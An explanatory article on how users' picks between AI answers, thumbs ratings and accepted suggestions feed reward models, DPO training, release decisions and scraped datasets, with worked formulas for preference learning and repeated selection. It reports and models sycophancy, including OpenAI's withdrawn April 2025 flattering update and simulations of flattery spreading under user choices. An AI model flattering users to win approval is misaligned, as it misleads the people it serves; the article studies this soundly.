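# How users' choices between AI answers shape later models

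## Where are people asked to choose between AI answers, and what is recorded?

Some AI products give a person two or more answers to the same request and record which one the person chooses. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT occasionally does this during ordinary use. Two replies appear side by side, with the notice "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT" and the question "Which response do you prefer?" above them, and the user clicks one. Each reply is a candidate answer, and the recorded choice of one over the other is a pick.

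Some users dislike being asked to choose. The person who quoted that wording, in the OpenAI forum thread *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, objected to testing the product for free and reported deleting any chat in which the question came up. In another thread, *Stupid Feature*, a user quotes a different notice, "Your choice will help make ChatGPT better," which is a claim about later versions of the product. A company can use these choices to decide which of two versions to release or to train the next model, so one person's choice can slightly change the answers other people get later.

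### Why one question gets two different answers

A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. It writes an answer by repeating that prediction, one word or piece of a word at a time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". The model gives each option a probability, and the software picks one at random, favoring the more probable ones. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers.

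Suppose "right" has a probability of 70%, "around" 20% and "back" 10%. Two separate runs would then pick the same word 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) and different words 46% of the time. A three-hundred-word answer takes hundreds of these draws. In most of them one word is almost certain, but an early difference affects every later prediction, so two long answers rarely match.

The ChatGPT notice mentions a new version, though, so two different models may have written the replies. Lambert's textbook on training models with human preferences, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces one such screen from the author's own use of ChatGPT. Lambert attributes the two replies, which were very close in content, to different test versions. A user cannot tell from the screen alone whether two replies differ because of the models or because of the random draw. A single pick reflects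 both, so the better model will lose some rounds to an unlucky draw.

### The forms the choice takes

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests A New Version Of AI Mode* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Google showed some users of AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, two responses side by side and asked which they preferred, and that the wording matched ChatGPT's apart from the product's name. Google also runs such comparisons in AI Studio, its site for people who build with its models. The site's policy page, *Feedback*, says users "might occasionally see" two responses to their prompt and calls the feature Inline Preference Voting.

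It is hard to establish how often any of these screens appears. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 cover details as small as account switching and audio uploads but have no entry on the comparison screen. Public knowledge of its frequency comes from users who happened to see it.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has published a result from comparisons on live traffic. In xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) the company described a "silent rollout" in the first two weeks of November 2025, when it sent a growing share of real traffic to early builds of a new model without announcing it. Over the same fortnight it ran what it called "blind pairwise evaluations", in which the judge does not know which model wrote which answer. The new model won 64.78% of them against the old one, or not quite two wins for every loss. xAI did not say whether the judges were users, hired people or other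 models, so the figure shows that live requests fed a comparison, and leaves open whether live users made the picks.

(Forum users tend to call the two-answer screen A/B testing. In an A/B test proper, randomly chosen groups of users get different versions of a product and the company compares what the groups do. Nobody in it has to see both versions, or to choose.)

A second kind of choice starts when the user asks for another answer. In Google's Gemini app, people can press a button to regenerate the latest reply and then move between the versions with arrows, as Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* explains. ChatGPT once let people do the same. ZhurinovBeket started the forum thread *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?* after the older versions vanished, and a reply there explains that "Try again" now replaces the earlier answer. Another user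 complained in *Restore previous-version toggles after Retry / Try again in ChatGPT Web* of having to copy out every important answer before retrying. Without the toggle, users can no longer settle on one version over another, so a retry shows at most that the first answer disappointed them.

Choosing between outputs is a normal part of using an image generator. Midjourney produces a grid of four pictures from a text description, and the user selects one to enlarge or develop. Lambert writes that image companies use records of which pictures people select to tune their models. Users don't experience the click as feedback, because they are just choosing the picture they want to continue with.

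Coding assistants go further in that direction. GitHub Copilot, from the Microsoft-owned code-hosting company GitHub, suggests lines of code while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts them, edits them or keeps typing. It usually shows one suggestion at a time, so the programmer chooses between that suggestion and writing the code unaided. OpenAI's coding agent Codex gained a related feature on 9 October 2026, in a test version for subscribers to the personal Pro plan. It guesses the user's next message, and the user presses Tab to accept the guess or ignores it. An accepted suggestion is a user signal, meaning any recorded reaction in a live product, such as a pick, a thumbs-up or a return visit.

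Some coding agents can make several attempts at the same job in parallel, and the programmer keeps one and discards the rest. In the feature OpenAI added to GPT-6 Pro in October 2026, by contrast, several agents work on different parts of one task, so there is nothing to choose between. The clearest documented case of votes on whole programs is Build Arena, a mode of AI Studio, where Google collects comparative votes along with the build instructions, the generated code and the resulting apps. Voters can judge these programs by running them, which usually gives them more to judge by than someone comparing two paragraphs has.

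ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Copilot also let users rate a single reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, without showing a second reply for comparison.

### What the companies say they keep

AI Studio has the most specific policy on users' choices between answers. When a user votes, Google records the prompt, the conversation, any uploaded files, all the response options on the screen, the one the user preferred and any written comment. It also records which model produced the response and under what settings. The rejected answers matter as much as the preferred one, because without them the record wouldn't show what the user preferred it to. Google says this feedback helps it develop its products and "machine learning technologies".

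OpenAI lets individual ChatGPT users opt out of training on their conversations. However, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if someone who has opted out still gives feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on "the entire conversation associated with that feedback". The page does not mention the screen that asks users to choose between two answers, but the notice on that screen describes the click as feedback, so the exception presumably applies to those choices too. If so, choosing one reply could allow OpenAI to train on a long conversation that the user had meant to keep out of training.

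Other companies make the same exception. xAI (2025) tells Grok users that feedback they volunteer after opting out may still be used for training, though it mentions only the feedback, not the whole conversation. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, changed its consumer terms so that it could train on chats unless users refused. Previously, users had to agree first. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, noted that Anthropic may still process content that users report through feedback, whatever their setting.

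According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user gives a Claude response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. It separates the record from the user's ID, does not combine it with the user's other conversations, and may use it to do research, study user behavior and train models. The record excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless someone copied it into the chat. Feedback records for Google's Gemini app do include personal content that Gemini fetched from connected apps, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. Trained staff review the feedback, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the account.

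In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub announced in March that its terms would change on 24 April. Since that date, it may train on what individual Copilot users do unless they opt out. The data it may collect include "outputs accepted or modified by you", which GitHub lists first, as well as the code around the cursor, file names and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Opting out at GitHub does cover everything on the list, including feedback.

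AI companies mostly leave business customers' data out of training. OpenAI does not train on it by default, xAI does not use it to improve its models, and GitHub exempts its Business and Enterprise plans. If the companies keep to these terms, the user signals that reach training come mainly from private individuals and include few judgments made inside large organizations.

### From single picks to a pressure

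A company wants answers that are correct and useful. It cannot check that across millions of conversations, so it measures something that usually goes along with it, such as approval. A measurable stand-in like this is called a proxy, the word Lambert uses for preference data. Copilot is an example. After a year in which it trained Copilot partly on the recorded work of Microsoft employees, GitHub reported "meaningful improvements", and the one it named was that programmers in several languages accepted more suggestions. Acceptance is decent evidence of good code, because programmers reject a lot of what is visibly broken, but an accepted suggestion can still contain a bug that nobody noticed.

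As Lambert points out, the answer a user picks is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong. *Stupid Feature* describes being asked to choose between two totally wrong replies. A pick also doesn't record the user's reason. Researchers at OpenAI built a dataset to address this gap. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) pairs disputed prompts with explicit scoring criteria, so that others can inspect why a crowd preferred an answer as well as which one it preferred.

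Companies commonly use people's choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores answers to requests. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people chose score higher than the ones they didn't. It can then score new answers without asking anyone. Preference training changes the language model itself, making it more likely to produce the kind of answer people preferred, often guided by the reward model's scores. A company may also use the choices only to compare two versions of a model, without training on them.

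Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that users see many pairs of equally correct answers in which one opens with a small compliment, and they pick that one 53 times out of 100. Twenty picks from one person are too few to reveal this preference. Over a hundred thousand picks, chance alone would rarely move the share more than half a point away from 50%, so the three extra points stand out. A reward model that learns from those picks will score compliments a little higher, and preference training will make them more common. This is selection pressure: repeated choices make whatever wins more common, even if no user asked for it and nobody at the company wanted it.

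Users can often see that their choices are being collected, but not how those choices push later models. ChatGPT's notice tells users that their click is feedback. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback features, describes users as participants in making later models, more active and willing than people whose writing ended up in a training set. That description is partly fair, but someone comparing two recipes is deciding what to cook and is not asked whether answers in general should become longer, warmer or more confident. A programmer who presses Tab to accept suggested code is not asked any question.

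Outsiders cannot see how much these picks affect the models. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says ChatGPT has a billion weekly users. If one in a thousand of them made one pick each week, OpenAI would collect a million a week. It has not published the actual number or the share used in training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI companies on 34 questions about how they build their models, including one about the main sources of usage data in training. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three points, and Midjourney earned none.

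On usage data, Stanford CRFM's score sheet for xAI, the *xAI Transparency Report*, quotes a privacy policy that says xAI may use ratings "to develop and improve our Service", and awards no point. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes a single phrase that groups together what "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". A low score means that a company has not disclosed something, and is not evidence that it trains heavily on users' picks. For a full score, a company must name its largest sources of usage data, but it could do so without revealing how much one user's pick counts compared with the judgment of a paid rater, a person hired to compare answers under written instructions.

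## How does a choice reach the next model?

A company that has recorded a user's choice can use it to train a reward model, train the language model on it directly, or count it in a test used to decide which version to release. Even if the company does none of this, the chosen answer can reach a later model if somebody publishes it and a developer collects it as training data.

Suppose again that a user sees two equally correct answers and picks the one that opens with a small compliment.

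### Training a reward model

The company labels the chosen answer the winner and the other one the loser. To connect choices with the reward model's scores, developers usually use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write r for the score and give the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

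P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here exp(r) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

Training compares these predictions with what people did. For each pair it computes a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

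loss = −log P(winner beats loser)

Suppose the reward model scores the answer with the compliment one point higher than the other answer. The loss is 0.31 if the user picks the compliment and 1.31 if the user picks the other answer, in which case the correction to the scores is almost three times as strong. Over many picks, the scores settle where the model's predicted probabilities match how often people pick each answer. If people choose the compliment 53 times out of 100, the gap between the scores settles at about 0.12, because exp(0.12) is roughly 53/47.

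Preference training then uses the scores in a step called reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to a large number of requests, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The usual goal is to maximize

average score − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β is a number the developers choose. Without this penalty, the model could drift toward answers unlike any that people had compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. It could also end up giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

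The best possible trade-off multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. With β at 1, the answer with the compliment goes from 50% to 53%, the same as the share of people who picked it. With β at 0.1, it goes to 77%. A real training run may stop short of that, but the example shows how a company can turn a slight preference into a strong habit by lowering β, without collecting any more picks.

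OpenAI described this whole process for the first ChatGPT, though its own trainers made the choices instead of users. The trainers ranked several alternative replies. OpenAI trained reward models on the rankings, used those models to adjust the language model, and repeated these steps several times.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. An update in April 2025 added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says the relative weights of the signals shape the model's behavior, but it does not give the weights. It mentions side-by-side preferences only as something it measures before a release. There is thus direct evidence that thumbs ratings became a reward signal. It is an inference that users' choices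 between two answers also train a reward model, but a reasonable one, since the notice on the two-answer screen tells users that their choice will improve ChatGPT.

Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that preference training works best when the compared answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Answers compared in a live product often meet that condition because they come from the current version or a test version, so a company might want to train on users' picks. However, Lambert also writes that whether a company trains on such picks or only evaluates models with them depends on the application, and that professional workforces produce the preference datasets for the most popular language models.

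Midjourney has been more open about training on people's choices, at least the ones they make on its rating pages. Its *V8 Rating Party!* invited users to pick the more beautiful image in each pair. In *High-res rating*, the company asked for more rankings and said they would help "tune the model". That could mean training a reward model or adjusting the image model directly. At one point Midjourney gave the 2,000 most active raters each day a free hour of fast computing, which makes them something between users and paid raters. There is weaker evidence that Midjourney also trains on the selections people make while creating their own pictures, namely Lambert's general statement that image companies do this.

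### Training the language model directly

A company can also skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the formula for the best possible trade-off, in which the score determines how far each answer's probability moves, and turned it around. If one knows how far training has moved an answer's probability, one can work out the score that would have moved it that far:

r(answer) = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the request

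The last term is the same for both answers to a request, so it disappears when one subtracts one score from the other. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap, the language model's own probabilities can take the place of the scores. The result is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

loss = −log σ( β × log(new(W)/start(W)) − β × log(new(L)/start(L)) )

W is the winning answer and L is the losing one. The label "new" marks the probability the model now gives an answer, and "start" marks the probability it gave that answer before training. As before, the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a gap into a probability.

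Before training, the predicted chance that a person prefers the answer with the compliment is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making that answer more probable and the other less probable. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the first answer and halving that of the other raises the predicted chance to only about 53%. The adjustment is strongest for pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. DPO, which includes the weighting, did as well as or better than the older method at summarizing texts and answering single questions. The models tested had up to six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards.

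*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied DPO to the reactions of real users, although those users had not chosen between two answers. The researchers had GPT-4 search 148,715 conversations between people and ChatGPT for messages in which users seemed pleased or displeased, such as a thank-you or a request to revise. GPT-4 found displeasure in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. A reply that drew a complaint became the losing answer in a pair. GPT-4 summarized what the user seemed to want, such as a precise answer that was not too elementary, and wrote a new reply to match, which became the winning answer. This produced 20,281 pairs.

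In these pairs, the user complained about an answer, and a model wrote the winning one by guessing what the user wanted. No user ever saw the winning answer. GPT-4 checked a sample of its own replacement replies against the summaries and judged that over 70% fit what the user had wanted.

Shi and colleagues trained three small models on the pairs, first to imitate the winning answers and then with DPO. Microsoft's Phi 3 won 15.4% of its comparisons before training and 32.4% after on Arena-Hard, a test in which a version of GPT-4 judges answers to 500 technical requests. Most of that gain had little to do with users, because the same model reached 30.5% after training on pairs that GPT-4 had both written and judged. Across all three models and two ways of writing the answers, training on the pairs derived from users gave scores 0.3 to 6.9 points higher on this test.

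The researchers acknowledge that the conversations also overrepresent complaints, because people comment more often when something is wrong. The experiment does show that a developer can change a model with users' ordinary messages, without hiring anyone to compare answers. But it was a research project, and the claim that a large company uses DPO on users' choices in its live product is still an inference.

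### Deciding which version to release

A pick can influence later answers even if no model trains on it. After a new version of a ChatGPT model passes earlier checks, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how they use the product. This is the use of side-by-side picks that OpenAI has documented.

xAI's account of Grok 4.1 makes a similar division between training and testing. During training, xAI used other AI models as reward models to judge style, personality and helpfulness. The blind comparisons on live traffic came during the rollout, as a measurement.

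In the example, if the answer with the compliment came from the test version, the user's click counts as one win for that version. The click doesn't teach the model anything about compliments. But releasing the test version brings in everything it does differently, so if it also writes better code, its wins on coding questions help get the compliments released too.

This could add up over several releases. OpenAI writes that it often tests many small changes to the training process independently and then combines them into one updated model. If users' picks help decide which changes are kept, the model can gradually become more flattering even if the training data contains no picks. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not said that picks play a part that early in the process. It has said that it released the April 2025 update because of positive signals from users, despite the doubts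 of some expert testers. It began withdrawing the update within days.

### Publishing the chosen output

In the remaining route, a choice reaches the next model through the output a user liked enough to keep, even if nobody recorded the choice. Outsiders can trace one such case in image generation, from the user's click to another developer's model.

In early 2023, many people used Midjourney through public channels on the chat service Discord. According to *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023), a study of how people revise their prompts, users who were satisfied with one of the four pictures Midjourney returned could send a command to enlarge it. Anyone in the channel could see the enlarged picture.

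Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) built *JourneyDB*, a dataset of 4,692,751 images, by downloading images and descriptions from this public chat history. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that only the images users had enlarged entered the dataset. It contains neither the images users passed over nor any record that they did so.

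The dataset has about 2.7 images for each distinct description, so people must have enlarged several images from one grid or run the same description more than once. An enlarged image was not always the single favorite, but each image is in the dataset because someone thought it worth enlarging.

Sun and colleagues built JourneyDB mainly to test how well AI models understand generated images, but other developers have since used it to train image generators. *E-MMDiT* (2025) describes a model trained on 25 million pairs of images and text, 4.4 million of them from JourneyDB. In a later stage, its developers trained it only on the AI-made part of the data, which was JourneyDB and a set of images from another generator. A Midjourney user who enlarged a picture in 2023 may therefore have very slightly influenced another developer's model two years later.

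Ferbach and colleagues proved that retraining on outputs people have selected works like preference training, even though the developer has no reward model and no rejected images. If users more often enlarge pictures with dramatic lighting, such pictures make up a larger share of the dataset than of Midjourney's raw output, and a model that imitates the dataset will produce more of them.

Using such a dataset doesn't always pass on the users' picks. *Growing Visual Generative Capacity for Pre-Trained MLLMs* (2025) reused JourneyDB's descriptions but generated new images for them, so its data kept the users' wording without the pictures they had chosen.

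For text, this route is mostly inferred. People post the AI answers they like, programmers publish code that began as an accepted suggestion, and developers train new models on text and code from the web. But a published paragraph rarely comes with a record of the versions its author rejected, so it is hard to measure how much selection went into it.

### What is missing from a pick

A pick records very little beyond which answer won, and it leaves out how much better that answer was. Someone who finds one answer slightly smoother clicks the same button as someone who avoids a serious mistake by choosing the right one. Developers sometimes ask raters for finer judgments and then discard the detail. In Anthropic's early work on Claude, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced each rating to a winner and a loser to train the reward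 model.

The Bradley-Terry formula estimates the gap between two answers' scores from how often people agree on the better one. This doesn't measure how much the difference matters. If 95 people out of 100 prefer the answer without a typing error, the scores end up 2.9 points apart. If only 60 out of 100 prefer the answer with the correct dose of a drug, because the others miss the error, the scores end up 0.4 points apart, although a wrong dose matters far more than a typing error.

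A pick also doesn't show whether either answer was right. Scores of 5 and 4 lead to the same 73% prediction as scores of −5 and −6. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a request doesn't change the predicted choices or the best model that training can produce. Picks can therefore rank the answers to a request, but they can't show whether the best of them is any good. Lambert argues that a model can still learn from a pair of wrong answers if the label is sound. This holds when the user picks the less wrong answer, but a user who can't tell which one that is may just pick the more appealing one.

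The reason for the choice is missing too. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists what a reward model has to compress into one number: honesty, tone, format, length and taste, but also the rater's culture and the design of the screen. The user who complained in *Stupid Feature* was once shown two answers that were practically the same, except that the first began with a capital letter, and a click on either would have counted as a preference.

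In *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)*, Midjourney wanted to improve how its model draws written words, and chose prompts that asked for text in the image. But it still told raters to select the more beautiful image, so a rater could follow the instructions and choose an image with a misspelled sign because its colors were better.

With enough picks, a reward model can separate some of the reasons behind them, because length, tone and accuracy vary from pair to pair. This is harder when these qualities vary together, for example when the longer answer is usually also the more complete one. Users' written complaints can give the reasons directly. The messages that Shi and colleagues collected often stated what was wrong, so GPT-4 could summarize it.

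*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that training on comparisons can go badly wrong even with unlimited data and a rater who never makes a mistake. The paper treats a language model as a set of strategies for answering and a rule for choosing which one to use on each request. Preference training changes the rule. The model can't recognize exactly what every request needs, so it has to use the same strategy on many requests that would be best served by different ones.

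Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cannot tell three math problems apart and can either answer directly or check its work first. The direct answer is worth 10 points on two of the problems and nothing on the third, where it contains an error. The careful answer is longer and worth 9 points on each. Users pick the direct answer on two of the three problems, so training on their picks favors it, even though the careful answer is worth 27 points in total and the direct answer only 20. Collecting more picks would not help, because users would make the same picks if the careful answer were worth only 1 point on each problem, in which case the direct answer would be the better choice.

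Zhao and colleagues call a strategy like the careful one a "compromise candidate", a term from election theory, because it does well overall but often loses on individual requests. They prove that for any model and any method that learns only from comparisons, there is some goal on which the result falls far short of the best the model could have done. This worst-case shortfall grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. The proof does not show how often real goals produce such a shortfall.

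This problem might be avoided if people are inconsistent in exactly the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. The frequency of their choices then reveals the size of the difference, and earlier researchers had proved that training can succeed in that case. Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify this assumption in practice. They also show that the problem returns under a variant of the formula in which an answer's chance of winning is proportional to its value rather than to the exponential of its value.

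One test of whether raters would penalize careful work used 50 problems, each with two correct answers, one that rechecked its own steps and one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the rater, preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. That preference is defensible when both answers are correct, since the direct one is quicker to read. It does harm if training extends it to harder problems, where rechecking would have caught an error. But the rater was a model, so the test is only weak evidence about people.

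For math and code, developers can often avoid the problem by checking answers with a program. That doesn't work for tasks like planning a trip or writing a research report, where someone has to judge the quality. For these, Zhao and colleagues recommend adding a small number of scores to the comparisons. The number of scores needed grows much more slowly than the number of strategies, and a score can be as simple as a flag on an especially poor answer. A thumbs-down is close to this, if the user notices what is wrong.

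## How much does choosing one of several answers change a model?

A single choice hardly changes a model, but a steady preference can change it a great deal if a company keeps only the preferred answers, trains the next model on them and repeats the process. How much the model changes depends mostly on how consistently people choose and on what else goes into the training.

Take a model that flatters the user in 30% of its answers, and assume that the flattering answers are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

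### Keeping the best of N

A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so its choices are perfectly consistent. In a method called best-of-N, a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This alone changes only what the user sees. The model changes when a company trains it on the highest-scoring answers. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 2, which Meta trained this way.

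If the scores follow a bell curve, one can calculate how much the winner gains in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. About one answer in six scores more than one standard deviation above the average.

| Candidates (N) | Winner's average score, in standard deviations above the mean | KL divergence, at most | Win rate against one ordinary answer, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 67% |
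| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 94% |

Each additional candidate adds less than the one before. The second adds 0.56 standard deviations, while going from four candidates to sixteen adds only 0.74.

To work out the KL divergence, rank every possible answer by u, the share of the model's answers that score lower. An answer with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. To win, it has to beat all N − 1 other candidates, which happens with probability u^(N−1), and it can come up in any of the N places. Keeping the best therefore multiplies its probability by

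N × u^(N−1)

With four candidates, the very best answer becomes four times as likely, an answer in the middle becomes half as likely, and the worst answers almost disappear. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the winners:

log N + (N − 1) × average of log u

Among the winners, log u averages −1/N, so the result is

log N − (N − 1)/N

For four candidates this is 0.64, so the winning answers are about 1.9 times as likely as before, on a geometric average.

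Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper limit. The derivation assumes that no two candidates tie. That is nearly true of long answers, because any particular wording is so improbable that the model hardly ever repeats it. The assumption fails for a question like "What is the capital of France?", where most candidates are the same. In the simplest case, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one is better. Best-of-N can at most make the better answer certain, which is a KL divergence of 0.69. The formula gives 1.84 for sixteen candidates and keeps growing as more are added.

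The win rates in the table follow from a shorter argument. If we draw N + 1 answers and set one aside as the ordinary answer, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the best. The best of the other N therefore beats the ordinary answer with probability N/(N + 1). Ties can only lower this probability.

A single trait can change a lot even when the KL divergence is low. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are flattering and the chooser always prefers flattery. With two candidates, the flattering share of the output rises to 51%, because the chooser picks a plain answer only when both are plain (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%). With four candidates it rises to 76%, and the KL divergence can still be only 0.45.

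Most scores depend on many things besides flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived an exact formula for how much best-of-N changes the frequency of any trait:

change = N × covariance(trait, u^(N−1))

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait are more common near the top of the ranking than overall. With two candidates, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)(2w − 1), where p is the share of answers that currently have the trait and w is how often the answer with the trait wins when the other lacks it. A trait that wins half the time doesn't spread. A trait that the model always or never shows doesn't spread either, because the two answers never differ in it and p(1 − p) is zero. Shapira and colleagues found a formula of the same form for preference training.

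With more candidates, the best answers are chosen more often, and this can even reverse the direction of the change. Suppose half of a model's answers contain a joke. One joke in five is brilliant and beats everything else, while the other four lose to any plain answer. When users choose between two candidates, the share of answers with jokes falls from 50% to 35%. When they choose among sixteen, it rises to 81%, because the set usually includes a brilliant joke. Choices between pairs alone therefore don't show what effect choosing from larger sets would have.

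### When people choose inconsistently

People are less consistent than a reward model. They disagree with each other, and the same person may choose differently on another day. Ferbach and colleagues describe such choices with the Luce rule, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. It extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two candidates to any number:

P(pick A) = exp(r(A)) / (sum of exp(r) over all N candidates)

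Suppose users pick the flattering answer in 60% of the pairs where only one answer is flattering. The Luce rule gives this rate if exp(r) is 1.5 for flattering answers and 1 for the others, since 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 60%.

Out of 100 pairs, 9 contain two flattering answers, 49 contain none and 42 contain one of each. Users end up with a flattering answer in all of the 9 and in 60% of the 42, which makes about 34. If the company trains the next model to reproduce the picked answers, 34% of that model's answers will flatter. In general, each round changes the share p to

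p + 0.2 × p × (1 − p)

The second round starts from 34%, and the share grows to 53% after five rounds, 76% after ten and 97% after twenty. Users' preference for flattery stays at 60 to 40 throughout.

Flattery grows fastest, by 5 percentage points a round, when about half of the answers flatter, because users then see the most mixed pairs. Rare traits take longer to spread. A trait that starts in 1% of answers and wins 60% of its mixed pairs needs about 25 rounds to reach half of all answers.

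Ferbach and colleagues work with a more general version of this step. The new model's probability of giving an answer x is the old probability times a factor H(x):

H(x) = average of N × exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + sum of exp(r) over the N − 1 other candidates)

The average is over the answers that x might be compared with. The fraction is the chance that users pick x. It lies between 0 and 1, so the factor lies between 0 and N. In the first round of the example, the factor is 1.14 for flattering answers and 0.94 for the others.

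Small sets of candidates limit how much a model can change in one round. When users choose between two answers, no answer can more than double its probability. If they choose from four by the same rule, the share of flattering answers rises from 30% to 37%, compared with 34% for pairs. With an unlimited number, it rises only to 39%, because inconsistent users often pass over the answers they like best on average. A perfectly consistent user who always preferred flattery would instead raise the share to almost 100%.

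### What repetition does to variety

Ferbach and colleagues proved that, when a company retrains a model only on picks, the average appeal of its answers, measured as exp(r), rises every round by at least

(N − 1)/N × variance of exp(r) / highest value of exp(r)

The variance measures how much the answers differ in appeal. In the example, the average starts at 1.15 and rises by 0.021, more than the 0.0175 the formula guarantees.

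This improvement eventually eliminates the differences in appeal that cause it. The average appeal can't exceed that of the most appealing answers, so the gains have to shrink, and they can shrink only if the variance does too. In the long run, the model gives only the most appealing answers it was able to produce at the start, in their original proportions. Two ways of flattering someone that tied for most popular would both survive, but anything even slightly less popular would eventually disappear. The proof doesn't show whether the popular answers are also the better ones.

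When users choose from very large sets, repeated rounds of picking and retraining give the same result as preference training. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r) and rescales, so t rounds multiply it by exp(t × r). Preference training gives exactly this result when β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 1/t. Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as one complete training run with β at 0.1. In the earlier example, training at that setting on a 53% preference for compliments led the model to give them 77% of the time.

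Choosing between two answers changes the model about half as fast as choosing from unlimited candidates. The share of flattering answers would take ten rounds to reach 76% with pairs, compared with five with unlimited candidates.

Ferbach and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. They trained an image generator on the photographs, had it make 50,000 pictures, selected 2,500 of them by simulated choice, retrained the generator on those and repeated the process. The scores came from a separate classifier that recognizes the ten classes with 92% accuracy.

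In one experiment, the score was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane. Within ten rounds, the generator was making almost nothing but airplane pictures. In another, the score was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became more and more unequal. Three separate runs gave similar results.

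Precision, a measure of how realistic the images are, rose in every experiment, so someone who judged the images one at a time could have concluded that the model was simply improving. A program made the choices, with the same hidden bias every time, so the experiments confirm that consistent selection narrows a model's output, but not that people's choices are this biased.

### Adding data that nobody picked

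The flattery example assumes that the new model reproduces the picked answers perfectly and that all users share one unchanging taste. Its most important assumption is that the company trains each model only on the answers users picked from the previous model, which no large company is known to do. OpenAI mixed users' ratings with other signals, and pictures that Midjourney users had enlarged made up less than a fifth of E-MMDiT's training data.

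Suppose that in every round a share a of the training data comes from a fixed reference source, such as text written by people or answers saved from the first model, and that 30% of it is flattering. The new share of flattering answers is then

a × 30% + (1 − a) × (p + 0.2 × p × (1 − p))

The share now settles where the pull of the reference data balances the push of the picks.

| Reference data in each round | Flattering answers in the long run |
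|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 35% |

Adding a little reference data preserves some plain answers, but most of the output still becomes flattering. When reference data makes up half of the training data, users' choices have almost no lasting effect. This works only if the reference data stays the same. If a developer collects it again from the web each time, and the web is filling up with answers that users liked enough to publish, the reference data will become more flattering too.

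Ferbach and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind. If users choose one option from each pair and two thirds of the data are reference data, the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds 0.69, however many rounds follow. When they mixed real photographs into the CIFAR-10 experiment in that proportion, the ten classes kept roughly equal shares. The average score from the classifier, which stood in for users, still rose for a while before leveling off.

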